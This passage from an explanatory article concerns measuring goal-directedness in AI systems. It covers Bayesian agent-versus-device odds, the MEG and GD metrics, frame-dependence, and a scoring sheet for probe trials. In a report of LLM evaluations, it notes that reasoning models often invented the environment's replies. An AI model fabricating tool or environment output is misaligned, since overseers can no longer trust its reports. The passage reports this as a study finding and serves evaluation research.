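| 10 | 0.99996 | 0.99996 |

The bottom row doesn't change, because neither kind of device is more likely to make the right move than any other in an unfamiliar context. Almost all the evidence for an agent therefore comes from unfamiliar situations, and ten perfect steps in one familiar context may provide none.

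A mistake weakens the evidence for an agent but does not rule one out. If the robot makes one wrong move, π_u drops from 1/11 to 1/330. With ten new contexts, the probability that the robot is an agent is still 0.999 under the original formula, but it falls to 0.68 if the mistake happens in a single repeated context.

The observer also has to decide what counts as a new context. Ten steps down a straight corridor are one context if the robot registers only "clear ahead", but ten if it also registers the distance to the far end. Under the original formula, the same trip gives a probability of either 0.87 or 0.99996, so an observer who describes contexts finely enough will mistake any system for an agent. One safeguard is to give each description half the weight on the device side, which lowers the probability to 0.93. A better one is to use situations that are new under any reasonable description,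 such as a closed corridor or a delay the robot has never encountered.

### Cleverer devices and other priors

These calculations assume that the device was designed without knowledge of plates and barriers, but a real designer might have that knowledge. Suppose the observer gives 1 per cent of the device side's weight to the rule "if the corridor is closed, go by way of the plate", with the same allowance for slips as the agent. This rule predicts all ten steps, so the device side scores about 1/100 × 1/11 = 1/1100. Even with ten new contexts, the odds in favour of an agent are now only 25 to 1, a probability of 0.96. More trips of the same kind would not change the odds, because the rule predicts them as well as the goal does. To raise the odds, the observer has to find a situation in which the rule and the goal predict different moves.

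In principle, the device side could include every computer program. Orseau and colleagues describe a version that gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. Some of these programs calculate the best moves towards a goal, so the device side can imitate any agent. The imitating program consists of a description of the agent plus an interpreter, which turns that description into behaviour. If the interpreter added only 10 bits, the odds for an agent could never exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, however long the record. Real interpreters are likely to be longer, which would raise the ceiling. Orseau and colleagues also consider giving less weight to programs that need more computing time, which greatly weakens this imitation. But then everything may start to look like an agent, because the time agents need for planning isn't counted. To compensate, they suggest penalising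 long descriptions of goals twice as heavily.

The starting odds matter too. If the observer thinks beforehand that only 1 robot in 100 pursues goals, the original formula gives a probability of 0.06 that the robot is goal-directed when the ten steps are in a repeated context, and 0.996 when they are in new contexts.

A system can have a high probability of being an agent without doing any planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network plays well even without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically would take an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot, so the method favours an agent. Kenton and colleagues would generally not count such a network as an agent on its own once its training has ended. The two definitions differ because a goal can be the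 best summary of what a system does even if the planning happened in training or in the designer's head.

### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

A system can also be goal-directed to a greater or lesser degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better than chance an observer could predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal. They express the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, and compare the system with model agents of every level of competence. For a single decision in situation s, a model agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to

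exp(β × E[U | a, s]).

At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β rises it chooses the best action more and more reliably. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = max_β E[ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/A)],

where π_β is the model agent's policy, A is the number of actions, and the average is over what the system really does. With several decisions, the terms add up.

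MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model agent also does so 80 per cent of the time, and its average log score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. The MEG is 0.69 for a mouse that always goes to the cheese and also for one that always runs away from it, because negative values of β count too, although they mention that one could give the second mouse's MEG a minus sign.

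For ten choices among four moves, the highest possible MEG is 10 × ln 4 ≈ 13.9. This is the natural logarithm of 4¹⁰, the same factor that made the ten new contexts informative. MEG is zero if the system's choices cannot affect the outcome.

Easy goals provide little evidence. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a 4-by-10 grid, with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the MEG of the optimal policy for reaching the target fell, because more policies now did well. But when they searched over many possible goals instead of fixing one, MEG stayed high, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares in particular.

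"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves a result about sub-goals. Suppose the corridor is always closed and, once we know whether the door is open, knowing whether the robot pressed the plate does not improve our prediction of the delivery. The decision to press must then score at least as high for opening the door as for delivering the parcel, so MEG cannot show which of the two is the top-level goal. To find out, the observer has to change the value of the parcel or reopen the corridor.

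MEG also depends on the observer's choice of variables. If the observer counts the system's own actions as the outcome, every policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a simpler measure based on whether a policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that only rarely give a reward.

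None of these measures separates a robot that doesn't try from one that can't succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by comparing a system's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀]).

R is the system's score, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score the system would get if it fully used its abilities. A weak system can therefore reach 1 by scoring R*.

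In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent, so the model should measure repeatedly. To find R*, the researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. A random pair averages 15 centimetres. If the simulated builder's towers average 17.2 centimetres and the model's average 16.1, the model's GD is 1.1/2.2, or 0.5.

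Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and then moved on, even though its output included a note that it should probably measure again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models kept roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something more general than skill at one task. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did somewhat better at the tower task but fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

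A low score has other possible explanations. A model may have learned in training to keep its answers short, which would discourage repeated measurement. Or it may fail to work out how to combine the smaller tasks, though judging by the researchers' logs, the models nearly always did. The results also cover only models from early 2025 and exclude those that reason at length before answering, which were hard to test systematically because they often invented the environment's replies.

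GD helps the observer interpret failures, but it cannot identify an agent, because a lookup table that always gives its best answer would score 1.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only shows how well the observer's model fits the system. In a grid with no cheese, no move is better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. If both directions lead into a black hole, the mouse's choice can't show whether it wants to reach the black hole. It is also unclear how narrowly to define a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese only if it can eat it now. If two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation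 quickly becomes unmanageable.

Orseau and colleagues accept much of this, and call their result a subjective probability that includes the observer's biases and background knowledge. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that any measurement of agency needs a reference frame. Shimi, Campolo and Collman (2021) discuss an older problem in *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. If maximising a utility function were enough to make a system goal-directed, a robot that spins its wheels against the barrier all night would qualify.

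But a result can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. Speed, for example, depends on a frame, and people who use the same frame agree on the speed. If the observers write down in advance the boundary between the robot and its surroundings, the contexts and goals they will consider, and the odds they start from, the robot's behaviour determines the answer. The utility function made to fit the record then does badly, because describing it takes as much information as describing the record. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions prominently and apply them only in suitable settings.

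Experiments can also resolve some of the ambiguity about goals. To test whether the robot's goal is to put the parcel on this shelf or on any shelf, the observer can fill this shelf and leave another free. If reasonable frames still give different values, the observer should report the range, such as 0.50 to 0.87 for ten steps in one context.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that other networks could not identify the task from the weights. This is weak evidence against the methods of the fourth step, because separately trained networks can store the same solution in different weights. The Sokoban researchers instead read the activations of a single network and used what they found to change its route.

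### Behaviour in new settings

Even if everyone agrees that the system is an agent, its past behaviour may reveal little about what it will do in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent has a model of the world, that the model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the old setting, and that the agent always picks the action it expects to be best. They then prove how much an observer can infer.

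In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. In the old setting, treatment A works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment B for 60 per cent. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that fit all the old data equally well. With the second drug, A works for 20 per cent and B for 80 per cent under one model, but A works for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent under the other. The observer doesn't know which model the AI has learned, so can't tell which treatment it will choose.

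They also give the exact condition for ruling out an action. In the simplest case, where each attempt either succeeds or fails, an observer can be sure that the agent will not choose b over a in the new setting only if

P(z and success | a) + P(z and failure | b) > 1.

Here z is the condition that will always hold in the new setting, and the probabilities come from the old setting. Suppose the corridor was closed on 10 per cent of the robot's earlier trips. Each term is at most 0.1 and the sum is at most 0.2, so without further assumptions those trips cannot rule out any action once the corridor is closed for good. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, no record of its earlier behaviour can rule out any action.

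These limits are a good reason to run probe trials. The observer can close the corridor and see what the robot does at a barrier, rather than infer it from what the robot does when the corridor is open. Bellot and colleagues also show that data from several settings, or knowledge about what causes what, can narrow the possibilities. For example, if the observer tosses a coin to decide whether to close the corridor, no hidden cause can link the closures to the deliveries, so the days with a closed corridor become a much better guide.

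Arghal and colleagues cite an earlier result that an experimenter who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and they doubt that agents built from language models meet these conditions. Several different probes therefore give better evidence than one long record, but they don't guarantee what the robot will do in a setting unlike any of those tested.

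### A scoring sheet

Before the trials, the observer should write down the frame, the fixed rules that might explain success, and what each rule predicts. Each result then changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(result | agent) / P(result | fixed system).

| Question | Favours an agent | Counts against an agent | Do not score if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the outcome control the action? | The robot leaves cancelled parcels but still delivers letters | It goes on delivering both | It could not understand the cancellation |
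| Does it find a new sub-goal? | It goes to the door plate, not the cupboard plate, on its first attempt | It keeps pushing against the barrier | It cannot see or press the plate, or does not know what it does |
| Does the sub-goal depend on its use? | It ignores the plate when the corridor is open or someone has cut the wire | It presses the plate anyway | It had no information about the change |
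| Does the timing serve the goal? | It chooses between the door and the corridor by arrival time | It obeys the display when it doesn't need the door, or keeps to an old threshold | It cannot read the display or measure the routes |
| Does an internal state guide the action? | Changing "plate" to "lever" sends it to the lever | It goes to the plate as before | The observer cannot alter the state cleanly |

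The sheet leaves out the delivery rate because a robot shouldn't lose points for being clumsy. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* points out that most accounts require only a minimal ability to reach the goal. The conditions in the last column serve the same purpose. If the observer can't check them, a failure should count only a little.

Weighing evidence against an agent also requires an error rate, because agents make mistakes. If an agent would press a useless plate on 5 per cent of trips and the rival rule would press it on every trip, one needless press divides the odds that the system is an agent by 20. GPT-OSS-20B's occasional trips to the useless key are therefore evidence against a goal, but they don't rule it out.

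The observer must not multiply results together as if they were independent when they have a common cause. One broken camera can make the robot miss the plate, misread the display and ignore the cut wire, and that is one failure, not three. Successes can share a cause too. The correct formula for two results is

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H),

where H is either "agent" or "fixed system". The second factor is the chance of the second result given that the first has already happened.

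Suppose the robot picks the right plate in five different layouts. An agent would get each one right with a probability of 0.9. The observer thinks that 80 per cent of fixed systems would guess, and 20 per cent would follow a blue sign that always hangs over the right plate. A fixed system then has a 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 chance of being right in any one layout. If the observer treats the five successes as independent, the odds for an agent are (0.9/0.6)⁵, or 7.6 to 1. This overstates the evidence, because a fixed system that follows the sign gets all five layouts right. The chance that a fixed system gets all five right is actually 0.8 × (1/32) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.225, while for an agent it is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the correct odds are 2.6 to 1. If the observer instead hangs the sign over a plate chosen at random in each layout, following it is no better than guessing, and the same five successes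 give odds of 19 to 1.
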